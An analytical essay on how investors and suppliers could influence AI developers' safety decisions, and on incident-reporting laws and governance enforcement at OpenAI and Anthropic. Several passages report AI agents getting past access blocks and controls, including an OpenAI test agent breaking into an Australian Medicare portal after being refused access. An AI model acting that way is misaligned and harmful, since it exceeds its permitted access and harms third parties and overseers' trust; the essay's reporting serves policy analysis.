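One contract effectively required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold itself, so the developer could not release a new model on its own service first. Such a clause could hinder a cautious launch in which the developer first tries a model on its own service, where it can watch for misuse, though it doesn't force anyone to release a model. OpenAI's promise to launch products first on Azure might also hinder such a launch, depending on the exceptions in the full contract.

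Information rights went much further than the quarterly accounts an ordinary investor receives. One cloud company saw its partner's revenue trends every week. The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to model specifications and to methods for developing, testing and deploying models. In at least one partnership, the companies placed employees in each other's teams, and a company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An investor with this arrangement may have little need for a board observer.

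Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, amid antitrust scrutiny, but a spokesperson said it would still receive information and the companies would meet regularly. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI partnership raises antitrust concerns FTC says* (2025) notes that none of the companies notified American antitrust agencies of these deals in advance, because of how they had structured them. An investor may forgo votes to respect the developer's mission, to avoid a merger review, or both.

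The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a test more relevant to safety. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. That requires much less than a majority of votes, and the CMA can consider board seats, financial ties and dependence on a supplier. In 2024 it investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It closed the Google case after concluding that Google had not gained material influence, and the Amazon case on the narrower ground that Anthropic's British business was too small for the deal to qualify for review.

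In March 2025, by contrast, the CMA decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control of its commercial policy, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA's decisions are limited evidence about Anthropic today, because it made them before Anthropic agreed to buy $110 billion of Amazon's services and before Google tied tens of billions of dollars to targets.

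### Bargaining power without votes

A supplier-investor can put pressure on a developer through computing power, credit or access to customers.

**Computing power** is the most direct source of leverage, because a developer without chips can't train models or serve customers. FTC staff quoted one cloud company as saying that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment to others or use it itself. If the partnership broke down, the cloud company would have to find a new customer, but the developer might have to shut down its products.

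Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. That estimate comes from an investment analyst, not from either company.

**Credit** lets a developer rent more chips than it could pay for at once. Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment from the chip designer Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. It can pay up to $42 billion of the rent in convertible notes instead of cash. According to Rijo's account of the contract, Anthropic can't get cash for these notes, so it can't use this credit to rent chips from a Broadcom competitor.

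The notes normally carry 9% interest, but a note issued during a "Breach Period" carries 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $10 billion of notes would grow in three years to about $13.1 billion at the normal rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. Nothing suggests that a safety delay would itself count as a breach. But if Anthropic withheld a model, ran short of money as a result and failed to meet its obligations under the contract, it could owe $1.6 billion in extra interest.

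Broadcom has also helped Anthropic borrow from others. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal for a new company to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) confirms that Broadcom is supporting the value of the equipment, up to the amount of the safest part of the debt. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Upgraded By DA Davidson After Anthropic IPO Filing*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some lenders considered withdrawing and that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent nearly two months securing their commitments. Broadcom could decline to give this kind of help with a later deal.

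**Access to customers** is the third source of pressure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their cloud services. These sales accounted for about $7.8 billion, or 48%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three also sell competing models, so a cloud company unhappy with Anthropic could promote its own model to the same customers.

Suppliers could use these rights to pressure Anthropic. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the fact that suppliers hold such rights does not show that any have used them this way, and there is no public case of a supplier demanding a release.

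### Google and Broadcom at Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed its relationship with two of its suppliers. The listing raised $107.3 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Of this, $26 billion came from a private sale of Class N stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Broadcom and the chipmaker AMD.

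The amounts in this table come from Zinner, who cites the final prospectus. They call for some caution because he shares his byline with a bot, but NDTV Profit had already reported from the October filing that a purchase by Google would reduce its later financing by the same amount.

| Supplier | Paid for stock | Financing on offer before | Financing left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion | $20 billion, with conditions | $10 billion |
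| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $5 billion, as it delivers chips | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Up to $42 billion in notes for chip rent | Apparently unchanged |

Google gave up some of its bargaining power when it bought more of Anthropic's stock. The purchase didn't add to the money Google had already offered, but it removed the conditions from half of that money. Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in its next model, postpones the release for six months and misses a revenue target. Before the listing, that could have cost it up to $20 billion of Google's financing, but now it could cost at most $10 billion, because Google can't take back what it paid for its stock.

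Broadcom's purchase made much less difference. The stock it bought has no vote, and $1 billion is small compared with a $125.2 billion lease. Any influence it has over Anthropic still comes from the chips and the credit. Zinner mentions no reduction in the $42 billion of notes, so the full amount is presumably still available.

The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on every funder for a while. Zinner estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion, including proceeds from extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Its contractual commitments for the year from September 30 total $70.7 billion, or about $5.9 billion a month. The new money would cover commitments at that rate for about 20 months even if Anthropic earned nothing, though it has other costs too. After that, its position could worsen, because its commitments over a much longer period total roughly $900 billion.

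### Do several suppliers cancel each other out?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it has too many suppliers for any one of them to have much influence. In a May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and Broadcom, and chips from SpaceX. It also described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one pool and can move work between them. If Amazon slowed deliveries to punish a delay, Anthropic could shift more business to Google, which would strengthen Amazon's competitor.

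OpenAI's experience supports this argument, since it was apparently able to loosen its contract with Microsoft once it had a second rich funder. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use Amazon's chips for some of its work. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, and soon afterwards it accepted a non-exclusive licence.

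Switching is still slow and expensive. FTC staff noted that software written for one kind of chip does not necessarily work on another. Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, and Anthropic would owe Amazon the full $110 billion even if it moved all its work elsewhere.

Competition between suppliers also doesn't remove the interests they share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn money when Claude sells, and all own Anthropic stock, so withholding a model would cost each of them money. Anthropic's managers could notice this shared interest even if the three companies didn't coordinate. The minimum payments make Amazon more patient, since it gets its $110 billion whether or not a particular model is released. But they make Anthropic less patient, because it must keep paying for chips while a finished model earns nothing.

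Having several suppliers is therefore good protection against one investor's threat and weak protection against the size of the bills.

### Terms that remain secret

Much more is public about Anthropic's contracts than about OpenAI's, because a company that lists its stock has to file important agreements. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. It blacked out the revenue targets for Google's money, the capacity targets for Amazon's, the prices of groups of chips and several conversion prices.

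OpenAI and Microsoft have not published their contract. The undisclosed terms include the cap on the revenue share, how the companies would choose the AGI panel, and any right Microsoft may have to be consulted or to receive information about safety. OpenAI may have to file some of these terms if it goes public.

Even then, American securities rules let a company omit terms that it treats as confidential if they are not material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would not consider them important. Safety is not part of that test, so Anthropic could lawfully keep secret the figures that would show whether a six-month delay would cost it Google's last $10 billion.

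## How are security and incident reporting kept apart from investors?

An AI developer can bar investors by contract from seeing model weights, source code or security plans. Incident reporting is also protected by law, because California, New York and the European Union require developers to report the most serious incidents, and no agreement with an investor can remove that duty. But the state laws have high thresholds, and California decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet its threshold. For incidents below the thresholds, a company mostly decides for itself whom to warn and when, sometimes while it is raising money.

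### Technical secrets

The standard American venture contract has exceptions for trade secrets and confidential information. These clearly cover model weights and source code, which are valuable because rivals don't have them, and they should cover security plans too. Test results are harder to classify, because an investor could argue that a failed safety test is ordinary business news, like the loss of a big customer. A developer can avoid this argument by naming test results among the things investors do not receive.

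A careful clause might let investors see total spending on security but not the design of the defences. It might also let them know that a release was delayed by three months, but not which test caused the delay. However, investors who know nothing about a model's failures can't press for caution, and some shareholders want more caution than managers do, as some of Meta's did over children's safety.

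Limits in an investors' agreement also don't stop an investor from getting information in other ways. Federal Trade Commission staff found that cloud companies received model specifications and development methods through their partnerships with AI developers. When an investor also supplies cloud services, the cloud contract therefore needs the same limits as the investors' agreement.

In its May 2026 safety document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. Encryption limits what a data centre's owner can read, but the computers that run a model normally have to work with the unencrypted weights. The framework restricts access to "authorized personnel" and has no separate rule for investors. Whether an investor's engineer could be authorized would depend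 on contracts that OpenAI has not published.

### Closing part of a board meeting

A board observer's rights come only from a contract, so the company can negotiate when the observer must leave a meeting. The company would remove sensitive pages from the observer's papers, and the chair would ask the observer to leave before the board discussed them. A developer should add safety incidents to the grounds for exclusion in the template venture contract. It should also reserve the decision to exclude for itself, because a board responding to an escaped model has no time to argue with an observer's lawyers.

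A director who represents an investor is much harder to exclude. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery treated a director's right to company information as nearly unlimited. The exceptions include a prior agreement, an openly formed special committee, and a serious enough conflict between the director and the company. The court noted that when everyone understands that a director represents an investor, the investor is generally presumed to be entitled to the same information. A developer with such a director could send incident reports to a committee that excludes the director, unless the company's charter gives investors' directors a seat on every committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided most of this problem by not giving board seats to their largest supplier-investors.

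### When a foreign fund buys 1%

American law imposes similar limits on some foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2020, its regulations have also covered small stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake of any size in such a business is reviewable if it gives the investor access to important non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a role beyond voting its shares in substantive decisions about the technology or data.

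A large AI developer probably qualifies as one of these businesses. The list of critical technologies follows export controls, which change often. But a company can also qualify by holding health information about more than a million people, and many people ask chatbots about their health.

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund pays $3 billion for 1% of an AI developer. If the fund buys non-voting stock and receives only quarterly accounts, CFIUS probably has no power to review the purchase, because financial information does not count as technical information. CFIUS can review the deal if the fund also gets a board observer, even one who never speaks, or if the developer agrees to brief the fund on how it trains its models.

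The parties can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS, but CFIUS can review a deal even if they don't. They must notify it at least 30 days before closing if the fund gets one of these rights and the developer would need a licence to export its critical technology to the fund. A state-owned fund must also give notice if it acquires 25% of the votes, far above the 1% in this example. CFIUS can clear the deal, impose conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. A fund that wants to close quickly therefore has a good reason to give up technical access and the observer seat.

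These rules protect national security, not the independence of safety decisions. An American fund can have the same observer seat without review, and CFIUS generally exempts qualifying Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand investors from the rules on small stakes. The foreign fund's bargaining power as a possible future investor would not trigger a review either.

### What developers must report

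California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
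- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers only certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Investors' losses from a fall in a company's stock value do not count as property damage.

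New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

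The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

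| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

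These differences matter most when someone steals a model's weights. If spies copy the weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not trigger a report in California or New York. The European code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have five days to report it.

New York also requires information about investors. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a private developer must name every owner of 5% or more, so OpenAI would have to list Microsoft. A developer with listed stock only has to name owners of 50% or more, and neither Amazon nor Google owns close to that much of Anthropic. Investors can look up Anthropic's large shareholders in its securities filings instead.

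### Incidents below the threshold

California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). That decision is consistent with the law's text, since no one is known to have died or been injured and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The attack came closer to fitting the category for deceptive models, because OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but the state would have needed to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

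OpenAI has asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would make developers more likely to notice such attacks, but requiring them to warn the victim would be a further step.

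### Can an investor's contract block a report?

An investor cannot use a private contract to stop a report that the law requires. The developer owes the duty to report to the state, for the public's protection, so an investor cannot release the developer from it. Section 3513 of California's Civil Code bars private agreements from overriding laws made for a public reason. SB 53 makes an exception for only one kind of contract, a developer's contract with the federal government, and only where the two strictly conflict. A court would be very unlikely to award an investor damages because a company had obeyed the law.

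A contract could still give an investor a chance to influence the company before it reports an incident. Suppose the investor is entitled to hear of every incident on the day the company discovers it, and to discuss the company's response. The investor would then have two weeks under California's 15-day deadline, or three days under New York's, to argue for a narrow reading of "critical safety incident".

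The contract matters much more when an incident falls below the legal threshold for reporting. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's billing system and nobody is hurt. SB 53 does not require a report, so a clause that forbids the developer from disclosing security matters without an investor's consent might be binding. Data protection law could still require a warning if the agent had read patients' records, and the directors could argue that their duties override the contract. But the hospital should not have to wait for a warning while the developer and the investor argue about the contract.

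A developer can prevent this with a clause that lets it report any safety or security incident to authorities, victims or the public without an investor's consent. The clause should also state that such a report never counts as a breach of contract or a missed target. It is unconfirmed whether any published investor agreement includes such a clause. The investors' rights agreement that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing is an obvious place to check.

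### Employees who report

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, if managers stay silent. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A confidentiality clause in their employment contracts could not prevent such reports, even if an investor wanted it there.

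An employee who alleges retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can protect the employee while the case continues and order a losing developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director appointed by an investor would therefore normally receive them, unless a report accused that director of wrongdoing. SB 53 gives covered employees no protection for going to a newspaper. Employees who don't work on these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

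### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI identifies its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires, which makes it much easier to enforce than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. A large developer that does not follow its own SB 53 framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, and the first three rows of this table come from its comparison.

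| Subject | Preparedness Framework | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside advice |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Changes to the document | OpenAI reviews it at least once a year | OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and publishes them within 30 days |

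OpenAI's promise to stop development would probably cost investors the most, and it appears only in the voluntary framework. OpenAI could weaken that promise under commercial pressure without breaking the framework it wrote for SB 53.

OpenAI (2026) presents the division differently. When it published the new framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because developers would make fewer voluntary promises if every one could lead to a fine. But the public then has to trust OpenAI to keep its most expensive promise.

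In the newer framework, OpenAI makes a serious commitment not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation unless the company had ignored its own written assessment. In the section on incidents, OpenAI describes how it investigates them and promises to meet the legal deadlines, but it sets no shorter deadline and does not require anyone to tell the Safety and Security Committee.

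California's attorney general could try to enforce the Preparedness Framework too. SB 53 defines a safety framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI states in the newer document that the two frameworks together describe its practices. OpenAI would reply that it has clearly named the document that counts as its framework under SB 53. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, because SB 53 penalizes such statements wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

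The penalties are small compared with what a delay could cost. If postponing a model would cost a company $2 billion, a $1 million penalty for releasing it would be 0.05% of that amount, though the bad publicity might cost more than the penalty.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test, and when the site refused it access to some information, it got around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent viewed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

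Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. They are in Australian time, which is why some reports date the breach to June 18.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
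| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done. It found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. None of the three laws would have required a report before that discovery, because their deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly can therefore take longer to report an incident without missing a deadline.

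OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry the same explanation in October and accepted that the company should have warned those affected much sooner. No public evidence shows that investors knew about the breach during those weeks or asked OpenAI to keep quiet.

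OpenAI made the delay slightly worse by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia then rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news did not reach the prime minister's office until September 19. Albanese complained about OpenAI's late notice, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

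The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in New York or California, since it caused no known injury or large loss. If it had, and the reporting period had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15 under New York's 72-hour deadline and by August 27 under California's. The state office receiving the report would have had no duty to tell Australia.

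Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected organizations immediately and was checking its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the time he spoke, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

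### An incident during fundraising

Investors can create a conflict of interest without asking a company to stay silent about a security incident. Suppose an AI developer valued at $500 billion is about to sell $30 billion of new stock. A week before the sale closes, it learns that its agent has broken into a hospital's billing system. Its finance team expects the news to reduce the valuation to $450 billion.

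At the original valuation, the new investors would get 5.7% of the company ($30 billion / $530 billion). At the lower valuation, they would get 6.25% ($30 billion / $480 billion). Warning the hospital before the sale could therefore cost the existing owners almost 0.6% of the company, worth about $2.8 billion. Those owners include the founders and employees who decide when to send the warning.

The new investors, by contrast, want to be told about the break-in themselves before they pay. Federal securities law also prohibits fraud in private sales of stock. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the antifraud rule's ban on misleading statements, but that half-truths can. If the developer had assured buyers that its agents never left their test environment, it would have to correct that claim. It might well tell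 the buyers in confidence and not tell the hospital until the sale had closed.

A developer can reduce this conflict by setting deadlines before an incident happens. If its rules require security staff to warn a victim within, say, 48 hours, and the finance team has no power to stop them, the size of the next stock sale matters much less.

### After a listing

Once a company lists its stock, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the public should hear of some incidents sooner. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

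Regulation FD also generally prohibits a listed company from giving important news to some shareholders without publishing it at the same time, unless they agree to keep it confidential. An investor that also supplies the company's cloud services could still hear of an incident early through its cloud contract if it has a confidentiality agreement, but it could not legally trade on what it learned.

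These rules protect investors, so they fit AI incidents poorly. Item 1.05 concerns attacks that endanger the company's own systems or information. The theft of Anthropic's model weights would probably qualify. If one of its agents broke into a hospital's computer systems, that might not qualify unless the agent had also compromised Anthropic's systems.

The incident must also be material to investors. The Medicare breach led to a government task force and a public apology, but it might not have met that test even if OpenAI had been a listed company. OpenAI's review of past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $180 million a year, which is a small sum for a company of its size.

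## Who can enforce, amend or remove the protections?

Members of the public can enforce almost none of these protections. At OpenAI, the public depends on two state attorneys general to enforce them, and at Anthropic, on the company and its larger stockholders. Insiders can change the protections more easily than the public can enforce them. OpenAI's nonprofit can consent to nearly any change, sometimes after giving California notice, and Anthropic's founders and employees can reportedly overrule its trust. A board can also lose a power in practice without any change to the documents, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023.

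### The attorneys general

A charity has no owners to sue directors who misuse its money, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and both states supervise it. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI cites a state law that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, holding them to their articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. The attorney general had these powers before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and paragraph 28 of the memorandum reserves all of them.

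The memorandum adds promises that California can enforce as an agreement. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone. California's promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so the attorney general could try to reopen the matter if OpenAI had hidden an important fact.

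The memorandum sets no penalties. If OpenAI broke a promise, the attorney general would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep it, for example by restoring the safety committee's right of approval. The nonprofit signed the memorandum, but OpenAI PBC is not named as a separate party. An order against the nonprofit should normally be enough, because the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, but acting through the nonprofit would take longer than ordering the PBC directly.

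The California attorney general's office can learn about problems in private meetings. Senior managers of OpenAI PBC must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to explain how directors who sit on both the nonprofit and PBC boards handle conflicts between their duties. It has also asked whether the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

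The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it, so the group can only ask the attorneys general to do so. They decide whether to sue, and they are elected officials with many other responsibilities. Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over the agreements.

### Stockholders and trustees

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders who think a PBC's directors have ignored the public benefit can sue only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a private company valued at $500 billion, that would be $10 billion of stock. Victims of a cyberattack by the company's model could not sue under the balancing duty, however little weight the directors had given their interests.

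A stock market listing greatly lowers this barrier. The minimum for a listed PBC is the lesser of 2% of its shares or $2 million worth. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to Zinner, so about 22,500 shares would have met the minimum. At the offer price of $83, 2% of the company's roughly 17 billion shares would have cost about $28 billion.

The statute bases the right to sue on shares owned rather than votes, so Amazon could sue with its non-voting stock. A charity could buy $2 million of stock and argue that Anthropic had neglected safety, and a hedge fund could buy the same amount and argue that the company had neglected profit. Either would have to show that the directors' decision failed to meet Delaware's very low standard.

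Few investors would sue to enforce OpenAI's mission-only clause, because enforcing it would make the board ignore their returns. The nonprofit is the natural plaintiff, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that purpose. Morley and colleagues say the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the equity for long enough, but they do not give the percentage or the period. Stockholders should be able to use the right only if the trustees break the trust's rules, not whenever they dislike a director the trustees chose. Still, a large investor could sue the trustees for disregarding profit, and the public has no equivalent right to sue if they disregard safety.

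The trustees' own rights are easier to enforce. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who has validly become a director. If Anthropic refused to seat a director elected by the trust, the trustees could petition that court directly. OpenAI's nonprofit could do the same.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars while it was only a nonprofit, tried as a donor to enforce its early promises. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them, and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025 a federal judge in Oakland refused to block the restructuring before a trial, but later let the main claims go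 to a jury.

According to press reports, the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The recapitalization stayed in place, and Not For Private Gain still described the same structure in September.

The case was decided on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk got as far as a trial because, as a donor, he could argue that he gave money for a stated purpose and had a personal interest in how the charity used it. A ChatGPT user with the same complaint would probably have lost at the start for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. Musk's argument will be little use for enforcing the 2025 agreements, because the people who have put money into OpenAI since 2019 were mostly buying a financial stake, not making a gift.

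Musk was also an imperfect representative of the public interest, because he controlled a competitor, xAI. But his suit produced sworn evidence OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily, including Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

### What OpenAI's nonprofit can change

OpenAI PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change, listed in paragraph 7 of the memorandum. Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the California attorney general at least 21 days' notice before granting any of four kinds of consent, which only partly overlap with the paragraph 7 list.

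| Change at OpenAI PBC | Nonprofit's consent | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the company or its material assets | Required | Required if control changes |
| Changing the mission | Required | Required |
| Changing the rest of the charter's public benefit article | Required | Not listed |
| Reducing the rights of the nonprofit's Class N stock | Required if the change harms Class N disproportionately | Required if the reduction is material |
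| Issuing more Class N stock | Required | Not listed |
| Creating other stock that votes on directors | Required, with exceptions for Class B stock | Not listed, unless it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Implied by the notice rule | Required |

The exceptions for Class B stock suggest that this stock carries some vote on directors, even though only the nonprofit can appoint them. This may be a vote on removing directors, but the memorandum does not explain it.

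The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a sale of control of the company, but it can then consent even if the attorney general objects. To stop the sale, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that it broke the law or the agreement. Two terms make such a lawsuit easier to prepare: the 21 days do not begin until the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

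The notice list includes changes to the mission but omits changes to the clause that makes directors consider only the mission on safety. The nonprofit could therefore argue that it may let the company delete that clause without warning California. The attorney general would have a strong reply, since paragraph 8 makes the clause part of the agreement, but by then the company might already have amended its charter. The separate duty to warn California before changing the safety committee's authority does not specify how many days' notice is required.

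All the consent rights in paragraph 7 last only as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 its board decides whether to give that stock up. Doing so would almost certainly count as a change of control, so California would get 21 days' notice. The nonprofit's directors would have to defend the decision as serving the mission, though most of them also help run the company it would free from those consent rights.

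### How stockholders can override Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can lose its powers without the trustees' agreement. According to Morley and colleagues, the original documents contained three ways to change those powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the company's directors. A large majority of stockholders could also vote for a change without the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe this third way as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees, and add that the required majority was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

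Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its claims, gives figures from the charter Anthropic had before its listing. Stockholders first needed 75% of the voting power, which another entry on the site defines as excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own stock. From about November 2025 they needed 85%, so holders of just over 15% of the eligible votes could block a vote against the trust. The AI model's checks are weak evidence, but they match the rising majority that Morley and colleagues describe.

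The charter also contained an alternative, so the 85% figure alone could mislead. According to the site, this alternative involved 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders. An earlier version combined majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, so the later one may also have needed investors' support. The founders therefore had a special role in removing the trust's powers even before they received their controlling share.

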